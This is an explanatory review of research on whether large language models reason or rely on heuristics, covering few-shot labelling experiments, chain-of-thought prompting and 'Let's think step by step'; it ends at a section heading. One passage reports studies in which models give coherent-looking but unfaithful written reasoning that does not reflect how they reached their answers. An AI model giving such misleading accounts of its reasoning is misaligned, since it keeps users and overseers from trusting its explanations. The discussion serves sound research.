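# Do large language models reason or rely on heuristics? The evidence from few-shot, zero-shot and self-correction studies

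## What "reasoning" and "heuristics" mean, and how they can be told apart

A large language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple numerical units, that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on passages with the last word missing. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example of "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which the network should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. After each guess, a training program adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, to make the actual next word more likely. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had about 175 billion weights. To write a text, the model produces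 one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

A prompt is the text a user gives the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only a question or an instruction, such as "What is 248 + 376?". A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples, or demonstrations, before the question, such as "15 + 27 = 42". The model's weights don't change, so any benefit has to come from reading the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The model can answer immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 with o1, write long chains of thought by default because their developers trained them further to do so.

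Three papers turned this vocabulary into slogans. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues called the models "decent zero-shot reasoners" when the sentence "Let's think step by step" is added to the prompt. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, though people tend to leave out the "Yet" when they repeat the title. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati remarked that "Large Language Models are Zero-Shot", followed by a reasoning task of one's choice, had almost become a meme.

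The slogans use "learn" and "reason" without defining either. Reasoning has many technical definitions, but the plain one in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* is enough to start from: reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Because each step depends on earlier results, a model that reasons this way should be able to solve problems nobody has posed before, and a wrong intermediate result should lead to a correspondingly wrong answer. A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer in many familiar cases without carrying out the full procedure. It can also succeed on new problems, which makes it easy to mistake for reasoning, but its errors should cluster where the rule and the full procedure give different answers. A model that has memorised an answer should get that question right, but this is no reason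 to expect it to succeed on similar questions.

### One sum, reached in different ways

A model could arrive at 248 + 376 = 624 in different ways. If the sum appeared in its training text, it could reproduce the answer. It could combine two partial rules, that the total is near 620 and that it must end in 4 because 8 + 6 does, and pick 624 as the nearest number to 620 that ends in 4. Or it could add in columns, writing 4 and carrying 1, then writing 2 and carrying 1, then writing 6. All three methods give the same answer, so the answer alone can't show which one the model used.

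Testing with unseen numbers separates recall from the other methods, but imperfectly, because there are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and a large collection of web text may contain many of them. The partial rules also handle most unseen pairs, as long as the estimate is within five of the true total. If 376 is rounded up to 380, the estimate becomes 630, and the nearest number ending in 4 is 634, which is ten more than the correct answer of 624. Column addition can also be wrong by ten, since forgetting the carry from the units gives 614. A single error is therefore weak evidence of which method was used, but a few hundred errors are more informative. Forgotten carries always make the total too small and happen only in sums that require a carry, whereas poor estimates can be too high or too low and also cause errors in sums without carries.

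Shortcuts work less well on longer numbers. There are about eight quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, and *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) puts the size of a pretraining dataset at roughly ten trillion tokens, so recall can cover only a small fraction of them. The estimate now has to fall within five of a total in the tens of millions. Partial rules should produce a number whose first digits and last digit are right but whose middle digits are wrong. Column addition needs no new facts for longer numbers, because two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 can combine in only 200 ways. Its accuracy can still fall with length, however. A procedure that gets each column right 99% of the time gets three columns right 97% of the time and fifty columns right about 60% of the time. Falling accuracy on long problems is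 therefore compatible with a real but fallible procedure, and how accuracy falls and which errors occur matter more than whether it falls.

Addition in an unusual number base is a different sort of test. In base nine, with carrying at nine instead of ten, 248 + 376 is 635. Recall and the two partial rules all give 624, because they rely on habits from base ten. A column procedure gives 635 if the number at which it carries can be changed. If it always carries at ten, it also gives 624, and the error looks just like a failure of recall. A right answer in base nine is therefore better evidence of how a model adds than a wrong one.

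The sum is only an illustration, and how actual models add is an empirical question. It also makes the alternatives look more exclusive than they are. Someone who adds in columns still recalls that 8 + 6 is 14, and one model could recall short sums, estimate medium-length ones and work through long ones. Nadgir and colleagues argue that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are ends of a spectrum, and that the position on it depends on how much of the preceding text is needed to determine the next token. Where a short stretch is enough, a model can learn the individual transitions and chain them into sequences it never saw. They proved that covering all but a fraction ε of the possible sequences takes, on average, at most T/ε random training samples, where T is the number of transitions, and that T can be a vanishingly small fraction of the number of sequences. In column addition,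 for example, 200 facts are enough to add numbers of any length.

They also moved a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, along the spectrum by training versions of it to solve equations for *x* in written operations ("subtract 10 from both sides"). Some versions wrote out the current equation after every operation, some every few operations, and one never did. Versions that frequently wrote the equation reached higher accuracy with fewer training samples, and their steps were more often correct when the answer was. But they were more fragile when the researchers inserted random operations into the steps, because a mistake in one written equation tended to spread to the next. The version that never wrote the equation was no more accurate than a model that gave the answer with no steps. So a model can write out steps while doing something very like pattern recognition. The experiment shows that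 the spectrum exists, but it used a small model on a narrow task and doesn't show where the largest models sit.

### Three questions that often pass for one

Much of the disagreement over whether models "really" reason comes from confusing three questions: whether their answers are right, whether the process that produces those answers generalises to other cases, and whether the written steps describe that process.

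It is easy to check whether a single answer is right, but a test score is harder to interpret because of contamination, the presence of the test questions or close variants of them in the training data. A correct answer to a contaminated question is still correct, but it is no longer good evidence of how the model will do on the next question. Mitchell's example in The Yale Review is GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Kambhampati compares contamination to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may have learned something about a candidate the first time anybody asked it, but now they mostly learn who has studied the question banks.

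Even a clean score does not show whether the process behind it generalises. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers very well, and could still do so when a control experiment withheld the diagrams. Some association between the wording of the questions and the correct answers had been enough. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reading the questioner's face, and failed whenever it could not see the questioner or the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst discovered this by changing one condition at a time, and most experiments on language models are attempts to do the same. A further difficulty with language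 models is that outsiders do not know what the training data contain. Mitchell admits to not knowing how to talk about transfer to new problems when a system has trained on nearly everything written in a field such as mathematics.

A separate question is whether the written steps match what determined the answer, which researchers call faithfulness. A model could write out the columns and carries of 248 + 376 correctly but get the total from an estimate and a last digit. It could also do the column addition internally and write nothing. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time, which suggests that a bias towards "yes" determined the answers, rather than the arguments.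 The rate reached 13% in one production model, but was 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched on. These rates include only mismatches that show up as a contradiction, so they could miss others.

The way reasoning models are trained gives a reason to expect only a loose connection between their written steps and their answers. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the usual procedure checks the final answer and then makes whole sequences that end correctly more likely, whatever steps they contain. In their maze experiments, models trained on steps that belonged to other mazes still found correct paths. Unfaithful steps are an unreliable account of how a model reached its answer, but they don't show that it used a shortcut. The process it did use might generalise well or badly.

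*The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar, 2025) criticizes the standard mathematics and coding tests because they score final answers, are often contaminated, and give no insight into the steps behind those answers.

### Where four researchers stand in 2026

Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, holds that language models perform "approximate retrieval". In his view, they rebuild likely continuations word by word from what they absorbed in training, rather than looking up stored answers as a database would. This is why they can produce novel text and also why they get things wrong. His early evidence came from Blocks World, a standard planning exercise. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems, but its performance plummeted when his group disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that ordinary planning software handles easily. He has since extended the view to reasoning models.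 In 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that this kind of retrieval lies "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching, and that the written steps help by adding text to the context that makes a good answer more likely. He does not dispute what the models have achieved. His account explains why defective steps can precede correct answers, but if combining familiar pieces in an unfamiliar order counts as retrieval, it is hard to say what result would count against it. The renaming test is more useful scientifically than the term "approximate retrieval" because a model could pass the test, and that would be evidence against his view.

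Mitchell is more agnostic. Mitchell says that reasoning models work and are more accurate than their predecessors, but that the text they write isn't necessarily faithful to their internal process, and much of it can be removed without harm. Mitchell worries that the answers may be right for the wrong reasons, which matters when people rely on a system whose results they cannot check. Mitchell is willing to call an AI solution to an open geometry problem creative, but insists that nobody yet knows how the model arrived at it.

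Sébastien Bubeck, of OpenAI, said of the same solution that "the whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," and that the model had no help from proof-checking software. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he argues that mathematics matters because one mistake anywhere in a long proof invalidates the whole argument, so a system that produces such proofs must be able to find and repair its own errors. He dismisses the critical puzzle experiments of 2025 as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He has a fair point, and every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine granted that failures on some tasks, especially by smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest systems. His claim that the model reasons "like a human" is harder to support. A correct proof shows that the answer is right, but not how the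 model reached it, and OpenAI has published only what it calls an abridged version of the chain of thought. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is more guarded. He told Nature, as The Decoder reported, that the models do "a form of reasoning" that need not be the same as human reasoning.

Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, would rather set aside the word "reasoning". In his view, the goal is a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". This standard is almost entirely about generalisation, and its advantage is that an experiment can settle whether a system meets it. It is also stricter than the standard we apply to people, who can add even though they make mistakes on fifty-digit sums. A pocket calculator would easily meet it, so the others must be arguing about more than reliable execution, but that may well be what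 matters most to people who have to use the results.

The kinds of evidence bear on these disagreements unequally.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting experiments | Add examples or instructions, or ask for a second look | Are the answers right, and under which prompts? |
| Reworded, renumbered and new questions | Change the surface of a test, or write a fresh one | How much of a score rests on contamination or familiar wording? |
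| Unusual rules | Keep the task and change a convention, such as the number base | Does the process generalise beyond the usual setting? |
| Longer puzzles | Keep the rules and add steps | Does the process hold up with length, and how does it fail? |
| Interference with the written steps | Delete, corrupt or replace steps | Does the answer depend on what the steps say? |
| Study of the network's interior | Trace and alter the internal computation | Which process produced this answer? |
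| Open problems | Pose questions with no known solution and check the proofs | Can a model be right where there was no answer to memorise? |

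## Few-shot experiments: do models learn from the examples in a prompt?

Before GPT-3, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on thousands of solved examples, which changes its weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried giving GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the task in the prompt instead. They compared zero-shot prompts, which contained no solved examples, with one-shot prompts, which contained one, and few-shot prompts, which contained as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

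Examples usually helped. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more, which was the best result at the time for a model that couldn't look anything up. But because the answer to one trivia question doesn't reveal the answer to another, the examples could only show what sort of answer the user wanted. A gain from examples is therefore not by itself evidence that the model learned a task from them.

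### Sums and scrambled words

Brown and colleagues therefore devised tests that required more than recall. One group tested arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems in each test and credit only for exact answers. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions and 80.2% of three-digit additions right. It scored 25–26% on four-digit addition and subtraction and 9–10% on five-digit problems. The next largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved only about half of the two-digit problems and less than a tenth of the other arithmetic problems.

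To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums, its developers searched the training data for the test's three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions, and a similar search found 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The searches would have missed sums set out in columns or tables, but these could hardly account for an accuracy of 80%, so GPT-3 is unlikely to have relied on recalling whole sums.

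"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, and concludes that it was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation". This is weaker evidence, because a rough estimate combined with a correct last digit can also miss by ten, and the paper doesn't report how many of the errors were on sums with carries and how many on sums without. Accuracy also falls too steeply for column addition with a constant error rate. Getting 80.2% of three-digit sums right corresponds to about 93% per column, which would give roughly 75% on four digits and 69% on five. GPT-3's method for three-digit sums, whatever it was, therefore did not transfer intact to longer ones.

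Arithmetic is a poor test of learning from examples, because a few dozen solved sums could hardly teach addition to a system that had not already learned most of it. Unscrambling words is a better test. Brown and colleagues distorted 10,000 common English words in each of five ways and included 100 solved examples in each few-shot prompt.

| Task | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
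| Remove inserted characters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Anagram, first two and last two letters in place | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Rotate the letters back | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Anagram, first and last letter in place | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

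GPT-3 could rarely do these tasks from an instruction alone, and such artificial tasks are unlikely to occur in web text. Brown and colleagues therefore thought that it learned them from the prompt, though they could not be certain. The last row fits this explanation poorly, because reversal is the easiest of the five rules to state, yet a hundred examples of it made no difference.

GPT-3 has trouble partly because it receives tokens, which average about 0.7 words each, rather than letters. That handicap applies to all five tasks, but reversal differs in that it leaves no stretch of the original word in order. Rotation leaves "inevitab" whole, and inserted punctuation leaves every letter in sequence. A plausible explanation is that the examples prompted GPT-3 to find the English word closest to the jumble, which it could already do after training on a web full of misspellings. Reversal requires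 a procedure that the examples did not supply.

In the limitations section of their paper, Brown and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether few-shot learning "actually learns new tasks 'from scratch'" or only recognises tasks from training. They suspected that the answer varies from task to task. They expected a model to learn translation almost entirely during training, but expected unscrambling words to be nearly new to it.

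### Random labels

If a model learns a task from its demonstrations, it should perform much worse when they are wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on 16 classification datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, and 10 multiple-choice datasets. They compared prompts with no demonstrations, 16 correct demonstrations, and 16 demonstrations with labels chosen at random from the task's possible labels. With random labels, a positive review could be labelled "negative".

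They tested six models, from one with 774 million weights up to GPT-3, using two methods. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the text, while the channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable. The models generally did better with correctly labeled examples than with no examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, models could keep most of the benefit of the examples. GPT-J, which has six billion weights, kept 97% of its improvement on multiple-choice questions with all-wrong labels, though it lost nearly ten points on classification.

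Min and colleagues then changed other features of the demonstrations to see which mattered. Swapping the example texts for random sentences from another source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Swapping the labels for random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method, which never has to produce a label. Listing texts without labels, or labels without texts, was about as bad as giving no demonstrations, and sometimes worse. For these tasks, then, the models had already learned in training to tell a good review from a bad one, and the demonstrations showed them what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible, and that an answer should follow each text.

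Min and colleagues distinguished two senses of learning. Their models did not learn new tasks if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the prompt, but they did if it also includes adapting to the prompt's texts, labels and format. Their result therefore does not prove that models don't learn from examples.

Random labels also limit what the experiment can show. In a task with two labels, a random label is right half the time, so 16 of them hardly support any rule. A person given sixteen reviews labelled by coin toss would probably ignore the labels and use their own judgement, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't learn. The experiment shows that recognising a familiar task is enough to do well on it, but not what a model would do with a consistent rule it didn't already know. The averages also hide some variation, since GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on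 a set of sentences from financial news.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

In a better test, the demonstrations follow a consistent rule that conflicts with what the model learned in training, or one that its training doesn't help it guess. For example, a prompt might contain four film reviews as demonstrations and "A joy to watch" as the review to classify.

| Text | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Meaningless labels |
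|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm and funny film" | positive | negative | bar |
| "Two hours I will never get back" | negative | positive | foo |
| "The whole cast is superb" | positive | negative | bar |
| "Dull from start to finish" | negative | positive | foo |
| "A joy to watch", if the model only recognises the task | positive | positive | a guess |
| "A joy to watch", if the model learns the rule in the prompt | positive | negative | bar |

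With correct labels, the last two rows give the same answer, so an ordinary few-shot score can't separate recognition from learning. With flipped labels, they give opposite answers. With meaningless labels, recognising that the task is about sentiment doesn't help, because nothing in the training data connects praise with "bar".

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models of many sizes on prompts whose examples had flipped labels. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would score as well as usual. Small models' accuracy barely changed. Text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped labels in more than three-quarters of cases. The original GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, so the flipped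 examples cancelled its usual preference without reversing it. When the labels were "foo" and "bar" instead, the larger models lost little accuracy and the smaller ones lost a lot. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM performed at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights but well above it with 540 billion.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, matters as well as size. It made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels but more resistant to flipped ones. When every label was wrong, the untuned model's accuracy could fall as low as 31%, while the tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. Flipped labels alone can't show whether a model that keeps calling a delightful film "positive" against all the examples is unable to learn the rule or has a strong tendency that outweighs it.

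Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, called the two abilities task recognition and task learning, and measured them separately on 16 classification datasets. To isolate recognition, they gave the examples random labels. To isolate learning, they used numbers or letters as labels and removed every hint of the task from the prompt. They also randomly reassigned the labels for each question, because the models tended to associate even "0" with "negative". Even the smallest models could recognise tasks. With eight examples, a GPT-3 variant with 350 million weights beat guessing by about ten points. Recognition hardly improved with model size or more examples, whereas learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the full GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary numbers as with real labels. This is consistent with its failure on flipped labels if GPT-3 could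 learn a labelling that its training left open but could not overturn one that its training had fixed.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, revisited the random-label experiment and rejected its conclusion. Accuracy depends only on which label the model rates most likely, so it stays the same if the model's confidence in the right label drops from 95% to 60%. When they measured the probabilities instead, random labels made predictions worse in nearly every case where the model could do the task at all, and the effect grew with the number of examples. For their largest model, LLaMa-2 with 70 billion weights, this was true of all nine tasks. Min and colleagues had used 16 examples in most of their tests and only one model with more than 20 billion weights, which would have kept the effect small.

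They also built a task that no model could have seen. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked the models to identify who had written each one. All but one did better than chance, and the LLaMa-2 models improved with more examples. Recognition alone can't explain this, because the training data may well have included authorship puzzles, but not the way these two people write to each other.

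Kossen and colleagues don't think this makes in-context learning equivalent to ordinary learning. With flipped labels, the models beat chance but remained less certain than with normal labels, and adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but then made no further difference. When the rule changed halfway through the prompt, the models also favoured whichever version was nearer to the question, even though they had seen both equally often.

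On these grounds, Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim by Wei and colleagues that large models override what they learned in training. They disagree partly about what "override" means. Wei and colleagues count a model as overriding its training if it follows the flipped rule more often than not, while Kossen and colleagues require it to become as confident in the flipped rule as in the normal one, so a large model can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

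However, flipped or meaningless labels do not make a task entirely new. A model that answers "negative" to "A joy to watch" may be combining two familiar operations, judging sentiment and giving the opposite. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning might be "an advanced form" of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern in the prompt to concepts from training. The same difficulty in telling learning from recognition applies to Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval".

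### Datasets from before and after training

Researchers who run a few-shot test assume that the model has seen only a few examples of the task. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) doubted that this was still true. They were concerned that training data might include solved examples of a task, which would give the model far more than a few examples even if no test questions had leaked.

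One study tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5-turbo and LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets with known release dates. It compared their results with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. Models were much more likely to beat this baseline on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones. The researchers then excluded every case in which a model could produce examples of the task on request, a sign that it had seen the task before. That left 51 combinations of a model and a later dataset, and the model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them.

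Later datasets might be harder. Li and Flanigan checked this with fine-tuned models and found no relation between accuracy and a dataset's year of release. They had also left out some tasks known to be difficult. But dates are still indirect evidence, and they acknowledge that other things could make performance differ over time. The comparison also relies heavily on older and weaker models, because few datasets postdate the training data of newer ones. It is good evidence that contamination inflated many few-shot scores of that period. But the claim that models can't learn from examples at all conflicts with the results on the private messages, which were certainly uncontaminated and on which most models still beat chance. Writing new test questions addresses contamination more directly, and later studies of mathematics did this.

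### What happens inside the network

These experiments infer a model's process from its answers. Researchers have also looked for the parts of the network that carry out that process. These networks are transformers, which contain attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more probable. If "Anna Kowalski" has appeared once in a text, an induction head will make "Kowalski" more likely after the next "Anna". Pan and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues with identifying these heads in small models in 2022, and Bansal and colleagues with finding them in large ones.

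Literal copying of this kind is enough to continue a repeated format, but not to classify a new review. For that, the model needs an internal representation of the task. A function vector, also called a task vector, is a list of numbers that represents the task. Researchers extract it while the model processes a few examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They then insert it while the model processes a new word with no examples, and the model gives the opposite.

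Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied when such transferable vectors form. Throughout the text, they could detect which task the prompt contained, but a vector that would make another copy of the model perform the task appeared only at certain tokens. Representing which task is in the prompt and being ready to perform it thus seem to be separate states of the network.

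*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes task recognition and task learning to different attention heads. In the film-review example, one group of heads moves the network's internal state into the region where "positive" and "negative" are the likely next words. Another group moves it towards one of the two labels. When the researchers disabled the first group, the models no longer recognised the task. When they disabled the second, the models mostly still gave labels of the right kind but chose the wrong ones more often. The paper classes induction heads and task vectors with recognition, so finding them in a model doesn't by itself show that the model learns new rules from a prompt.

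The two abilities may interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked them during training and found that they competed, and that stronger competition went with worse few-shot performance. It also found that two small models combined could outperform one with more than twice as many weights.

Transformers can also do more than recognize familiar tasks. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer working on artificial tasks reached 78.3% accuracy with correct labels, but only 49.6%, which is chance, when the labels were shuffled. Min and colleagues found a drop of only 0 to 5 points, which suggests that the effect of the labels depends heavily on whether the model already knows the task.

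### New tasks and unfamiliar prompts

Researchers can know exactly what the training covered when they use a small network and artificial data. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear rule. Each task was a hidden list of ten numbers, *w*. The prompt gave pairs of *x* and *y*, where *x* was another list of ten numbers and *y* was the result of multiplying each number in *x* by the matching number in *w* and adding the products. To predict *y* for a new *x*, the network had to infer *w* from the pairs. The squares of the numbers in *w* always added up to one, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The researchers trained the networks on tasks within a chosen angle of one pole and tested them on tasks from the whole sphere.

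When the training tasks extended less than about 120 degrees from the pole, the networks did well inside that region and worse outside it. When the tasks extended further, the networks did almost equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where they had never trained. They beat a method that assumes every task comes from the training region, which could at best pick the nearest task in that region. So a transformer can learn from examples of tasks outside its training region, provided the training tasks were varied enough.

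The networks perform much like least squares, the standard statistical method for such problems, but *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* disputes the inference that they have learned that method. A network trained only on linear rules is also very different from a language model.

In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) theorize that demonstrations retrieve a task that is similar to the training tasks or composed of them. For example, if a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA, the rule could be "capital" or "largest city", and the answer could be Washington or New York. Adding Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul shows that the rule is "largest city". They prove that the error on an unseen prompt is at most on the order of κ^(L²) times the worst error on a training prompt. κ, which is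 greater than 1, measures how far the new prompt is from training, and *L* measures how sharply the error changes over that distance. *L* is large when the examples are ambiguous. The bound grows so quickly that it guarantees little for tasks that are both ambiguous and far from training, though it doesn't show that models must fail on them.

For language models proper, the evidence favours a position between the two original accounts. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examined the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies at many points in training. The paper concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm (a procedure that would work whatever the content).

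An experiment with images illustrates this middle position. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models that accept images a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs were visible. Models often answered two, the usual number for a bird. The researchers then added other pictures with correct answers to the prompt, such as one of a five-legged dog. Across five kinds of task, 16 demonstrations raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, by 27.2 points on unusual pictures but by only 2.9 on normal ones. If the examples had taught only the answer format, accuracy should have improved similarly on both. The examples seem to have shifted the model from recalling a typical peacock to counting the legs in the picture. But they helped much less where the model was poor at the visual skill,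 a result similar to GPT-3's with a hundred examples of reversed words.

Some few-shot studies test more than the choice between labels. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context (2026)* describes a test in which a model must infer a layout, such as a line, from the prompt and then use it to solve another problem. Open-weight models represented the layout internally but made little use of it. The leading reasoning models did much better but did not fully solve the task, and their errors did not come from failing to learn the rule in the examples.

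*CL-bench* (2026) is closer to ordinary work. Its tasks depend on material that is in the prompt but was not in the training data, such as new domain knowledge, rule systems, procedures, or laws that the model has to derive from data. In February 2026, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Newer models have since appeared and may score higher. The tasks also demand careful reading and long chains of inference, so a failure could come from problems with either of those or with learning from the prompt. A model that can learn from sixteen reviews that "foo" means negative may still be unable to apply an unfamiliar rulebook.

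## Zero-shot experiments: what "Let's think step by step" showed

The demonstrations that Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 paired each question with a bare answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working to each answer. In the paper's opening example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the demonstration explains that 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. It answered 27 after a demonstration with a bare answer, but after one with working it subtracted, added and got the correct answer, 9. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 1,319 test questions, eight demonstrations with working raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. Models much smaller than 100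 billion weights didn't benefit, and tended to write fluent steps that made no sense.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning itself caused the improvement. In one control, the model wrote dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed, which gave it extra computation but no content. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. In both controls, the model scored about the same as when it gave only the answer. Writing only the equation helped with problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where much of the difficulty is turning the story into an equation.

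### One word problem, two prompts

These gains came with demonstrations, so they may have been due to few-shot learning. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) removed the demonstrations. One of its problems is to work out how long Megan's candy will last if she gets 11 pieces from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day. The first prompt contains the question and the start of an answer, "Let's think step by step." The model then generates the steps, in which Megan has 16 pieces, 8 for the first day and 8 for the second. The second prompt repeats the question, the phrase and these steps, and ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model adds "2", and a program takes the first number it finds as the answer. In the ordinary zero-shot version, "The answer (arabic numerals) is" comes straight after the question, and the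 model's output was 3 days.

Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests on text-davinci-002, using 12 datasets. They repeated nearly all of these tests with a plainer ending, "The answer is", instead of endings that specify the format, such as "(arabic numerals)" or "(Yes or No)". The table shows accuracy on ten of the datasets before and after adding "Let's think step by step".

| Dataset | Task | Ending that specifies the format | Plain ending |
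|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic stories with several steps | 17.7% → 78.7% | 22.7% → 79.3% |
| GSM8K | Harder arithmetic stories | 10.4% → 40.7% | 12.5% → 40.5% |
| SingleEq | Easy arithmetic stories | 74.6% → 78.0% | 78.7% → 78.7% |
| AddSub | Addition and subtraction stories | 72.2% → 69.6% | 77.0% → 74.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, five options | 68.8% → 64.6% | 72.6% → 64.0% |
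| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions that combine facts | 12.7% → 54.8% | 54.3% → 52.3% |
| Date Understanding | Working out a date | 49.3% → 67.5% | 33.6% → 61.8% |
| Shuffled Objects | Who holds what after three swaps | 31.3% → 52.4% | 29.7% → 52.9% |
| Last Letters | Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% → 57.6% | not tested |
| Coin Flip | Is the coin still heads up? | 12.8% → 91.4% | 53.8% → 87.8% |

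"Let's think step by step" helped most on problems with several steps and didn't reliably help with easy arithmetic or everyday knowledge. Adding the phrase also worked better than giving the model eight examples that showed only the answers, which reached 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K. Eight examples that included the working did better still, at 93.0% and 48.7%. The phrase also raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%, so the effect wasn't limited to OpenAI's model.

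One CommonsenseQA question, which asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be, shows how reasoning in steps can make an answer worse. The model picked the expected answer, a child's room, without the phrase "Let's think step by step". When the phrase was added, the model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and so answered "house". Nothing in this reasoning is false, but the expected answer is the first association, and further inference leads away from it.

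### How the baseline changes the gain

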